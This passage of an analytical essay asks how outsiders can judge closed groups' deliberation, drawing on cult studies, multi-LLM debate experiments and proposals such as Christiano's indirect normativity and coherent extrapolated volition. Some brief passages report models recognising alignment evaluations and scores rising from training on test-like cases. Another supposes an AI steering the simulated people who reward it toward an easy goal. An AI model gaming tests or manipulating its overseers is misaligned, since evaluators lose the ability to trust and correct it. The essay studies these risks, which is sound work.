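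A better comparison for the outsider would be with groups that are strange and strict but sound, because a scale that distinguishes a notorious sect from a student Bible group may not distinguish that sect from a Carthusian monastery. Researchers would also need answers from current members and from people who left for unrelated reasons. Even then, members can report only what they noticed, so the islanders would give Ruth a good score.

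### How many guests stayed?

Critics of the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea, claimed in the 1970s that it brainwashed people at residential workshops. The British sociologist Eileen Barker tested this claim in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) by following up about a thousand people who had attended workshops in the London area in 1979. Around nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years, so fewer than one in twenty became lasting members.

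A technique that fails with nineteen guests out of twenty is not irresistible. Barker's figures are also much better evidence than interviews with members or angry former members, because she started with everyone who visited. An outsider should ask any recruiting group how many people have visited, how many joined and how many are still members.

However, the figures do not show that the people who stayed had reflected. A church that keeps 4% of its guests will have 160 convinced members after 4,000 visits, which is enough for a manipulator. A sound but demanding community might also keep only 4%, since few people want to give up their careers and possessions even for a good reason. Low recruitment is therefore evidence against brainwashing, but it does not help distinguish reflection from subtler kinds of capture. It also does not apply to children born into a group, who could not go home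 after a weekend as guests could.

### When most groups are sound

If capture is rare, most of the groups flagged by even an accurate checklist will be sound. Suppose 2% of groups are captured, and a checklist correctly classifies 90% of both captured and sound groups. Of 1,000 groups, 20 are captured, and the checklist flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 sound groups.

P(captured, given a flag) = 18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

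A clean result is more informative, because only two of the 884 groups the checklist clears are captured. So a checklist like this is better at reassuring outsiders than at identifying captured groups, provided a manipulator has not learned how to pass it.

Outsiders seldom pick groups at random, which makes the checklist's flags more reliable. If a fifth of the groups they examine are captured, perhaps because someone has already made a specific complaint, 69% of the flagged groups will be captured. But the checklist may be less accurate for these groups. Close-knit communities with strange moral views tend to have strict rules and strained relations with outsiders whether or not they are captured. If the checklist wrongly flags 30% of the sound groups instead of 10%, the share of flagged groups that are captured drops from 69% to 43%.

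Nobody knows what proportion of groups are captured. Vie publique, a French government information service, reports that complaints to Miviludes more than doubled between 2015 and 2024. The increase may reflect more abuse, more awareness of abuse or both. Complaints also can't show how many groups gave nobody reason to complain.

False alarms can also make a checklist seem more accurate than it is. A group that officials have wrongly flagged may stop inviting visitors and start warning its members about the authorities. The next inspector will then find secrecy and hostility to the outside world, both of which are on the French list.

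### Distrust of outsiders

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks this kind of hostility is what traps people in a bad group. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), he distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, members do not hear other views, perhaps because all their friends think alike. In an echo chamber, members may hear other views all the time, but the group has taught them to distrust anyone who does not share its core beliefs.

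The difference affects what an outsider can do. Ruth's library has created a bubble, and supplying the missing books might be enough to end it. But suppose she had also taught the islanders that mainland writers defend the family only to protect their own wealth. The books would then have little effect, and the islanders would see each angry letter from the mainland as evidence that she was right.

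Jennifer Lackey, who also works on the philosophy of testimony, replies that an echo chamber is bad because the sources its members trust are unreliable, not because of its structure. Someone who listens only to competent doctors and dismisses every seller of miracle cures hears only one side and is better off for it. If people trust unreliable sources, hearing a greater variety of unreliable sources would not correct the problem.

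Lackey seems right about what makes a belief well founded, but an outsider can't apply her standard directly because the outsider doesn't know whether the group's sources are reliable. An outsider can at least see Nguyen's sign, systematic distrust of outsiders. This sign also bears on whether members would find out if their sources were wrong, which Lackey's standard leaves out. A group that dismisses all criticism may have been right so far, but it has lost one of the main ways to discover a mistake. Systematic distrust of outsiders is therefore a better sign of degeneration than of capture.

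A sound group surrounded by error would often systematically discredit outsiders too. Quaker opponents of slavery had good reason to distrust what slave owners said about it. Suppose 80% of captured groups discredit outsiders in this way, while 10% of sound groups do so when the society around them is mostly right about the disputed question and 60% do so when it is badly wrong. The sign is then eight times as likely in a captured group as in a sound one if the outsider's society is right, but only about 1.3 times as likely if it is wrong. The outsider can't know how strongly the sign indicates capture without some idea of whose morality is mistaken, so this apparent process test depends partly on a content test.

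In a narrower version that depends on it less, the visitor asks whether members distrust outsiders about everything or only where they can point to a particular bias. Woolman thought slave owners misjudged slavery because they profited from it, yet he stayed in their houses and argued with them. A group that also rejects what outsiders say about medicine, the weather and its own finances needs a much better reason for its distrust.

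The visitor can also look at how members react to criticism. If people on the mainland would condemn the islanders' view 95% of the time whether it was right or wrong, their condemnation is no evidence either way. Members who expect it may reasonably be unmoved, but those who become more confident each time someone condemns them are making a mistake, whatever the truth about the family.

Another check is to ask members to write the best case for the view they reject, then ask people who hold that view whether the case is fair. The islanders would probably do badly, because Ruth left out the best replies to her books. A bad result would not prove capture, since a group that has forgotten its old arguments would do badly too. A clever leader could also train members to pass, but only by letting them learn the opposing arguments properly, which is risky for a leader who relies on keeping those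 arguments out.

### When observers change the group

All these checks require an observer, whose presence can change how a small group behaves. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter wrote the most famous study of a closed group from the inside, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The three psychologists and their paid assistants joined the group by posing as believers. They reported that when neither flood nor saucers came, the committed members believed more firmly and began seeking converts.

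Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' recently unsealed notes. He found that the group had sought converts for months before the date. It broke up soon afterwards, and Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she had not really expected a physical rescue.

The notes also show how much the observers contributed to the beliefs they were studying. One observer, Elizabeth Williams, introduced herself with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin took her arrival and another observer's as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams later faked messages from extraterrestrials for a member she disliked. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the authors and their assistants made up a third of the membership. Ruth told her doubters that other people already agreed, and the observers gave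 Martin's followers much the same false impression by pretending to believe.

Riecken had the most influence. Members called him Brother Henry, and Martin told him he was the favourite son of God. He wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message. On the night of the expected rescue, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, went after him. Riecken told him that his own faith was weakening and asked for help. Laughead replied at length that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write a new message, which said the group's goodness had saved the world.

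Both the speech and the message became evidence for Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people committed to a belief find ways to protect it from contrary facts. Kelly says Riecken prompted both. An outsider who read only the book would conclude that the members had preserved their belief on their own, even though a man they revered had first shaken their confidence and then restored it.

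Kelly may go too far in rejecting the book's conclusions. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly concentrates on the search for converts and gives too little attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs in general. Gulyas also doubts that the study's faults do much to weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance. The theory does have other evidence behind it, but his objections barely address the evidence of interference. The researchers were also a small group with a shared conviction, and a reader's comment on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong post, points out that they kept their theory after an unfavourable test and went on to win many converts to it.

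Covert observers can watch people who won't put on a show, because they don't know they are being studied. But covert observers have to pretend to believe, which gives the group false evidence. Open observers don't have to lie, but they give a leader time to prepare. Either way, it helps to keep a full record of what the observers said and did, as Festinger's team did. Without their notes, Kelly could not have discovered Riecken's part in the events of that night.

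A visitor to the island would face a milder version of the same problem. If the visitor asks sixty people separately whether they ever had doubts, some may compare answers afterwards and learn that others had them too. That would be good for the islanders, but a secret ballot the following week would partly measure the effect of the questions. The visitor should hold the ballot first, and give more weight to letters and minutes that the islanders wrote before anyone came to study them.

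## What happens when AI models deliberate among themselves?

Researchers can rerun a discussion among language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, under different conditions. They give several models a moral question, let them exchange messages and keep every word. Then they start the same models again, with no memory of the discussion, and change one thing. A visitor who has questioned the islanders can't do this to find out what they would have said if nobody had asked. Companies have already replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the exact rates matter less than how the results change from one condition to another.

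### Speaking at once or in turn

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The posts were those on which the human commenters disagreed most. In one format, two models gave a verdict and an explanation at the same time. If the verdicts differed, each model read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

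GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its discussions with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. These figures understate the difference because they include discussions in which the models agreed immediately. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed about 464 of the 1,000 quarrels. Gemini then changed its verdict in about 412 of them, and GPT-4.1 in six.

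When the models spoke in turn, however, GPT-4.1 strongly tended to go along with the model that spoke before it. GPT-4.1 and Claude gave the same verdict 66% of the time when neither could see the other's answer. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude agreed only about 40% of the time. Pooling all their experiments, Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that the odds of GPT-4.1 giving a verdict were 8.7 times as high when it had seen another model give that verdict in the same round. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and only 1.05 for Claude.

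An outsider could therefore have called GPT-4.1 stubborn or conformist, depending on the format. The same may be true of people, so a visitor to the island should find out who usually speaks first in the evening discussions and whether members ever write down their opinions beforehand. If Ruth always speaks first, the group's agreement is weaker evidence than if she spoke last.

The models' original instructions prioritized the correct verdict. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them to give weight to consensus as well, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict five times as often with Claude and eighteen times as often with Gemini. But Claude and GPT-4.1 reached consensus only slightly more often, in 93.8% of cases instead of 90.6%. Models that answer at the same time can each switch to the other's verdict and still disagree, as some pairs did.

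The models' stated reasons tended to converge along with their verdicts. In discussions that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the values they appealed to rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. This pattern suggests persuasion, but a model that gave in first and then adopted the other's reasons to explain its new verdict would also produce it. The discussions would probably score high on the Deliberative Reason Index in either case.

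### Neutral members, biased group

A group can develop a preference that none of its members had at the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a model play a simple game, usually in populations of 24. Two copies at a time each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy had access only to its last five rounds and was not told it belonged to a larger group. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three of Meta's Llama models, and every model's populations came to agree on a single letter.

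When choosing between Q and M, copies with no memory showed no significant preference. Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. But separate populations of the same model still tended to settle on the same letter, because a copy's reaction to failure depended on which letter it had tried first. A Llama 3.1 copy that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third choice, M was already ahead by 56% to 44%, and its lead was self-reinforcing from then on.

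This weakens the argument from separate groups, which assumed that chance would rarely lead eight evenly divided farms to the same answer. If a hidden leaning gives each farm a 90% chance of choosing one answer, all eight will choose it 43% of the time, even if a survey on the first day finds opinion evenly divided. The choice between Q and M had no right answer, so agreement among many populations was no evidence for either letter. Copies of one model share every quirk, so populations made up of different models would be a better test.

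Ashery and colleagues also added copies that always chose the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population in Llama 3 to 67% in Llama 2, depending partly on which letter the group already favoured. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any added copies. So when a small faction converts a whole community, an outsider can't tell from its success how much it contributed, because the community may have been about to change anyway.

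A group's values can also be wrong from the outset. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played people whose values came from the World Values Survey and held repeated conversations. Few of these simulated people changed their values as the conversations went on (1.9% with GPT-4o and 6.4% with the small model Gemma-4-E4B, on the stricter measure). Yet the population's values became distorted, with many moderates moving towards traditional values and a concern with survival. The measure of drift compares each person's first two conversations with the whole history, so it misses any distortion already present in those two. An outsider who starts watching a group after it has formed could likewise mistake stable values for accurate ones.

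### Groups that accept more harm

Moral discussion among models can push them all in the same direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ on dilemmas about harming one person to benefit more people. Each model rated the harmful act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), both alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself that talked for six rounds to try to reach consensus.

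Being in a group raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80% when the harm was direct, as in pushing one person to their death to save five. The odds did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch. All six models moved towards the utilitarian answer, the one that does the most good overall, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three.

Three of the six models come from the same developer, Alibaba, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if all six had been developed independently. Also, a model on its own wrote one answer, while the groups wrote for six rounds, so some of the shift may come from writing at greater length. It would be fairer to compare the groups with a single copy that argued with itself for six rounds.

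One transcript shows such a shift. A parent in an occupied country must choose which of two children to hand over to a doctor who will kill the child, or else lose both. The copies' ratings of making the choice rise one point at a time from 2 to 5 and then stay there. Nearly every message after the first praises the one before it. The main reasons for a higher rating, that the parent is acting under duress and can save one child, are already in the first message. The most notable addition is the phrase "moral resilience", which praises the choice without adding a reason to make it. Many readers will think 5 is a better answer than 2, but an outsider with the full record can see that new arguments do not explain most of the change.

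People showed a similar shift in an earlier experiment by Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami. Participants judged dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. The joint verdicts were more utilitarian. But according to the highlights in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), the discussion did not change individual judgments, and people consented to verdicts they did not necessarily accept. An outsider who heard only the joint verdict would have thought the group had changed its moral view.

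In other experiments, people were less willing to sacrifice a few to save many when they decided in groups. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* reports that utilitarian judgments fell from 52.9% when people answered intuitively to 43.7% when they deliberated and 37.0% when they discussed the dilemma in groups. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, adults were more likely to choose inaction in groups than alone.

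It is also unclear why the models shifted. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* examined the same question in people. Keshmirian and colleagues say it found that groups care more about consequences but no less about moral rules. They attribute the shift in some models to greater impartiality, but their table of results for individual models seems to show the reverse, with most models becoming less impartial and more willing to use harm as a means. Because the text and the table conflict, an outsider can't rely on either explanation.

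### Bliss without an argument

When two copies of a model talk to each other, the conversation can turn to unexpected subjects without anyone prompting it. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' testing and behaviour, describes a "spiritual bliss" state. When two copies of Claude talked freely, they turned to consciousness and their own existence in 90% to 100% of conversations. Many went on to long expressions of gratitude, then to cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, emoji and almost empty messages. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the models to do this. Even in tests where the models had an assigned task, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns.

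The result replicates very well, but no evident argument in these conversations leads from a greeting to cosmic unity. A likely explanation is that each copy answers warmth with slightly more warmth. If every message strengthened a leaning by 20%, thirty messages would multiply it by more than 200. Copies of the same model start with the same leaning, so they tend to end up in the same place.

A human community that ended in shared ecstasy would probably call it a discovery. An outsider with a full transcript can at least check which messages gave a reason for the next step. If none did, the final view may still be true, but the fact that many copies of Claude reach it is almost no evidence for it.

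### Can anyone measure the reasoning itself?

Full transcripts also let researchers try to score the quality of a deliberation. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, ran more than 600 simulations with Llama 3.3, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten copies of a model talked for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator put them under growing pressure, including shaming, threats of exclusion and loyalty tests. The copies could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write monologues that only the researcher saw.

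Fukui, a psychiatrist who has worked with sex offenders for twenty years, has seen some patients learn a treatment programme's vocabulary perfectly without changing their behaviour. To look for something similar in models, Fukui compared how closely they repeated the words of their ethical instructions with how deeply they seemed to deliberate. The depth score counts phrases such as "if … then", "from her perspective" and "another option". Two other scores measure whether a model applies the same values to different dilemmas and how often it refers to others as particular individuals.

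GPT-4o mini generally repeated its instructions most closely but had the lowest depth score, averaging 4 in English compared with 44 for Sonnet 4.5. This is some evidence that echoing ethical language is different from deliberating. But the depth score also counts words, so a model that wrote "from her perspective, another option would be to wait" before every answer would look thoughtful whether or not the phrase affected what it did next.

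Differences in output length make the scores harder to interpret. In English, each copy of Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 112,000 characters, and each copy of Qwen3-Next about 45,000. Per 1,000 characters, Qwen3-Next scored 0.87 for depth and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39, which reverses their order. GPT-4o mini was still last at 0.09. Llama and Sonnet 4.5 were about equally consistent, but Fukui interprets Llama's consistency as repetition and Sonnet's as principle because their depth scores differ. Fukui acknowledges that this interpretation depends on an unvalidated measure. The study can distinguish the vocabulary of the instructions from the vocabulary of deliberation, but it can't show that either results from reasoning.

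Having someone judge the reasoning is not clearly better. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 work through moral cases in four steps. More than half the time, the main ethical theory behind the reasoning changed from one step to the next, for example from duties to consequences. An automated scorer rated almost none of these switches as justified, but human annotators endorsed them in 94.4% of 90 judgments on a sample. Either the scorer was too strict, or people accept a smooth transition too easily.

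A transcript is more useful for checking what a group has lost. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines how models lose facts and converge on similar positions as they deliberate. It recommends tracking whether evidence, uncertainty and legitimate disagreement survive the discussion. An outsider can do some of this without following every argument. If the island's nurses once reported that small children cry for their mothers at night, the visitor can search later minutes for a response. If the group stopped mentioning the report without ever answering it, the group became more certain by forgetting evidence.

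### Changing the premises

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) present the same dilemma repeatedly, changing one thing at a time, to see whether the advice changes. This method does not rely on how the reasoning sounds. They ran 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-pro. A scripted user gave one reason for an action and one against it. Another model rated the advice from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

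In some conversations the user added a relevant fact. For example, someone wondering whether to expose a resort's unethical practices might add that they have no internet access and are leaving in two hours. Such facts moved the average advice by up to 0.66 in dilemmas from everyday life. Talk about the weather made no difference. So the models did respond to reasons and ignore obvious distractions.

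The models also responded to things that should not matter. Reversing the order of two reasons changed whether the model recommended the action in 13% to 22% of cases, and the last reason tended to have more influence. Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases. When the user stated an opinion, GPT-5.4-pro and both Gemini models moved towards it by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant movement. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, since models can give different answers to identical prompts, but chance would not consistently favour the last reason.

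This test distinguishes reasoning from the vocabulary of reasoning better than Fukui's scores do, because a model can't pass just by using thoughtful phrases. If the order of two reasons decides the verdict, something other than their merits is affecting it. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a detail like the weather is easy to ignore. A harder test would add a detail that feels relevant but isn't, such as a vivid description of a harm that will happen whatever the person decides.

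Someone also has to decide which premises are relevant. Ruth would say that a parent's special love for their own child is irrelevant to how the island should share its food, and most people on the mainland would disagree. Settling questions like this requires the content test again. Tennant and colleagues also studied one model at a time with a scripted user, so their results don't show how a group of models would respond.

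### Tests that models recognise or train for

All these measurements assume that models behave in tests as they would elsewhere. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Restarting a group removes its memory of earlier observers, but the models may still suspect that someone is watching now.

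Training can also raise a score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) found that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. If developers trained a model to give the same advice whichever reason came first, outsiders would learn less from the order test about how the model handles reasons in general. Outsiders should therefore keep some of their tests secret until they use them.

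### What carries over to people and emulations

A visitor could use some of these methods on the island. For example, the visitor could write a short case that the group has never discussed, give it to everyone and tell a random half what Ruth thinks about it. If the members who were told her opinion agree with it more often than the rest, they are deferring to her to some extent, and the visitor can find this out without understanding their moral theory. But people remember, so the visitor can't ask the same person both with and without Ruth's opinion. Comparing two groups of thirty leaves a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so only strong deference would show up clearly.

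These experiments show that groups can agree repeatedly without a shared reason, but we can't use their rates to estimate how often human groups do. Copies of one model resemble one another far more than islanders do, and their discussions last for minutes. They also have no homes or friendships to lose by dissenting, and no children whose lives could show them that they were wrong.

Emulated humans would resemble both language models and people. Researchers could record and restart them like language models, but whoever chose among the runs would gain a new way to steer the result. Unlike the models in these experiments, emulations would have the memories and loyalties of particular people, so the evidence on human conformity would apply to them more directly. As with the reconvened juries, agreement among copies of the same people would add little evidence. The emulations' makers would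 also need to compare each one with the original person before the deliberation began, because a distortion present from the start would not show up later as drift.

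## Could an outsider trust an emulated deliberation?

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes an emulated group more closed than any village, because nobody would ever run the emulation. An AI would have to work out what the group would conclude and act on that. Christiano thought this was the first exact definition of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

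### From a brain scan to a number

The definition starts with one real person, whose brain researchers record in great detail. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, explains that Christiano defines the virtual person as the simplest mathematical system that fits the recordings. This virtual person gets an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory.

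In replies to readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his announcement of the idea on the forum LessWrong, Christiano described what would probably happen next. The virtual person would make a pleasant place to work, then a community of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. The community would take as long as it needed to decide what should be done. It would then return a single number, which the AI's only goal would be to maximize.

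Because they have unlimited computing power, the people deliberating can control an AI in detail by returning a single number. They could simulate the AI and its surroundings, watch what it does, and return a high number only if they approve. They could even reward it for replacing itself with a different kind of AI.

No real computer could run all this, so the AI would have to reason about the result, much as people guess what a friend would say. Christiano hoped that it could at least work out that the community would disapprove of torture, if necessary by asking real people. One reader doubted this. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code that nobody can practically turn back into the original. An unlimited computer could recover the recordings by trying every possibility, so the definition would still pick out the same community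 and the same number. But an AI with ordinary resources could learn nothing about people from the hash. So a goal can be defined exactly even if an AI can't tell what it requires.

Drift and capture could both affect the community. The first person would choose all the other members, their books and their rules, which is more power than Ruth has on the island. Readers pointed out that this person would have to keep their values steady while building a society, and might settle down with an attractive simulated companion instead. Small early choices could have large effects later. Christiano himself noted that the person would soon realise they were hypothetical, which might change their view of how much hypothetical people matter. Another reader worried that if human values are partly selfish, the simulated people would tell the AI to serve them rather than the rest of us.

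The AI might also influence the community without sending it a message. If the people inside simulate the AI to decide how to reward it, a clever AI might behave in whatever way would get them to set it an easy goal. One reader thought the people inside should refuse to let the AI in. Christiano replied that they would let it in once they were powerful enough, because letting it in is how they would control it.

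### Coherent extrapolated volition and the last judge

An older proposal starts with everyone alive instead of one person. Yudkowsky set out the original version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) and later summarised it in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only to the extent that most of these extrapolated people would want the same things. Yudkowsky recommends this only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal.

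In Christiano's version, the simulated people decide for themselves how to reflect, whereas Yudkowsky's version sets the conditions in advance and requires broad agreement. Agreement among billions of extrapolated people may be much weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single AI would do all the extrapolating, and one mistake in its method could affect every person in the same way. If that happened, their agreement would be no better evidence than that of the tobacco-funded studies.

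Yudkowsky's 2004 paper also proposed a "last judge", who could look at the result and veto it. This is a content test. A judge with ordinary moral sense would stop an AI from starving left-handed children, but a Roman judge would have vetoed the abolition of slavery. The judge might also approve a future that looks wonderful to anyone who inspects it but is terrible to live in. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, calls such futures "siren worlds".

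A veto also becomes weaker each time someone uses it. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 5% of bad results, and after each veto the developers adjust the process and try again. If every result is bad, the chance that the judge approves one within fourteen attempts is 51%. Yudkowsky has also considered giving a veto to the extrapolated wishes of his institute's donors, weighted by the share of their income they gave. That would add a second deliberation that outsiders can't observe.

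*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that giving a judge a veto doesn't make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. Nobody can yet reliably tell a good aim from one that would lead to something far worse than extinction, and the judge would have the same difficulty.

### Failures that outsiders can foresee

Armstrong argues that the output of an idealized deliberation can't define human values. People can already describe ways it might go wrong, such as social pressure or surroundings that slowly warp the participants. If outsiders can recognise these results as failures, they must be judging by some standard other than the group's conclusion.

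One reader replied that the people inside could foresee the same failures. They could quarantine part of their community, study it from outside and fix whatever went wrong. Armstrong objected that this answer works for almost any problem, because it leaves everything to wiser versions of ourselves. The people inside might notice a problem only after it had changed them. A larger and more varied group would be more likely to notice it, but would also create more opportunities for social pressure.

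Armstrong's point about definitions seems right, but the output of a deliberation can still be evidence, just as a jury's verdict is evidence of who committed a crime without defining who did. Developers could treat the output this way and have the AI remain open to correction. They could also warn the participants about known failures before they start, as another reader suggested and Armstrong accepted. If someone had warned the islanders in their first year to check any claim that everyone else had already agreed, Ruth's lies might not have worked.

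Christiano and a critic have debated the related question of whether outsiders need to understand good reasoning or only to copy people who reason well. A "white-box" understanding would explain what good reasoning is, why that account is correct, and why a particular method comes close to it. A "black-box" understanding would show only that a method gives nearly the same answers as a group of people in safe and supportive surroundings. An emulation copies good reasoners without explaining why their reasoning works.

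The critic doubted that black-box evidence could ever be strong enough. Nobody has data on where centuries of philosophical reasoning lead, and a method that matches the ideal group on ordinary questions might differ on rare ones. Christiano answered that he would happily use a toaster designed by an engineer less capable than himself if he had watched the work and tested the result, even without a theory of how engineers think. The critic replied that people have long experience of toasters and textbooks and know that they rarely ruin anyone's thinking. On moral questions the critic has the better argument, because there is no test of a moral conclusion as simple as checking whether bread is toasted.

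Christiano later suggested HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") as a way to avoid centuries of unsupervised thought. A person answers a question with help from a machine that imitates how the same person would answer with that machine's help. Each copy can pass smaller questions to further copies, so none has to think for very long, and outsiders could inspect any of the written messages between them. The critic objected to a practical version of this, arguing that hearing an argument changes people in ways they can't write down. Discarding those changes every ten minutes leaves less time for drift, but it also loses the kind of learning that comes from ten years in a village without weapons.

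### Shelter from competition

Christiano would like to separate deliberation from competition more generally. AIs would earn money and defend people while the people took their time deciding what they wanted. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, fears that this would remove the competitive pressure that keeps human reasoning on course.

In Dai's account, today's habits of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through competition. Some societies imposed them by conquest, and others adopted them to avoid being conquered or to live as well as their rivals. People also use their beliefs to show what kind of person they are, as they do with clothes, so Dai thinks that without competition, standards of reasoning may change as randomly as fashions.

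Christiano grants that competition is an important check on deliberation and finds the prospect of losing that check scary. He expects careful people to build substitutes for it early on, and he sees little evidence that societies commonly get stuck permanently. He adds that insecure property and threats of violence seem essential to many cases of serious backsliding.

Dai thinks failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses a 10% loss from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thinks competition might halve the easy failures but would not prevent most of the hard ones, so on his figures, losing competition would reduce the future's value by about five percentage points, or somewhat more. Both estimates are guesses about humanity as a whole, and an emulated group would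 be smaller and more isolated.

Competition is also a poor test of morality. The Moriori suffered for refusing to kill, and slave-owning empires prospered for centuries. Competition is better at correcting practical mistakes, such as those about ships and harvests. People who keep making such mistakes may be reasoning badly about other things too, but an emulation with unlimited resources would remove this warning sign because harvests wouldn't fail. Outsiders could partly restore this check by giving the emulated people practical problems, without making them fight to survive.

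### The 2026 debate

Dai (2026) has since questioned whether more time to think is what people mainly need. *The Long (Self-)Correction* responds to the "long reflection", the idea that humanity should first protect itself from catastrophe and then take as long as necessary to decide what to do with the future. He thinks people are too flawed to build extremely powerful AI because they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, care a great deal about status, and are easily led astray by flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments. He hopes that humans have somehow made progress on these faults over a very long time, and might continue if nobody gets the power to stop them.

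The philosopher Toby Ord, who described the long reflection in his book *The Precipice*, replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. People have made dramatic moral progress over the past three thousand years, even when very few were free to think about such questions. If humanity removes the traps and allows enough time, ideally thousands of years, Ord thinks it should get there. Dai answered that in the early stages nothing can guarantee that the process will stay on course, or that overconfidence won't lead people to end it too soon.

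Dai's and Ord's positions both count against relying on emulation, though neither of them was discussing it. Copies of people would have the faults on Dai's list. Ord is wary of giving the reflection a formal structure because that might make it easier to get stuck, and an emulation needs such a structure before it can begin. One reader added that people often correct themselves only because others with different blind spots point out their mistakes. A community of copies of one person would have nobody to do this.

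By contrast, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), writing as a guest of the research group Forethought, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and change their values in response. Such AIs could be more virtuous than people, as well as more intelligent and much faster.

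Bentham's Bulldog sets several conditions to be met before the handover. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals. They should be good at philosophy, far more intelligent than people and unwilling to lock in their current values. They should also have done well at less important work, such as running a company, and their preferences should be stable, changing only for good reasons. Outsiders could check how well an AI runs a company, but to check that its preferences change only for good reasons, they would have to recognise good reasons, which outsiders to a closed group can't reliably do.

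How sure people need to be before handing over depends on how bad a mistake would be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the right theory, and that a world nobody steers towards any moral goal would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If the best world is worth 100, the unsteered one is worth less than 1. If a failed handover were worth nothing, a 2% chance of the best world would justify the risk. But if captured AIs would create a world as bad as the best one is good, the chance of success would have to be about 50%.

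### Tests that only an emulation allows

Nobody could test the community in Christiano's original proposal, because nobody would run it. If researchers instead emulated sixty people for a hundred years on real computers and kept a complete record, they could test that community in several ways that a visitor to the island can't.

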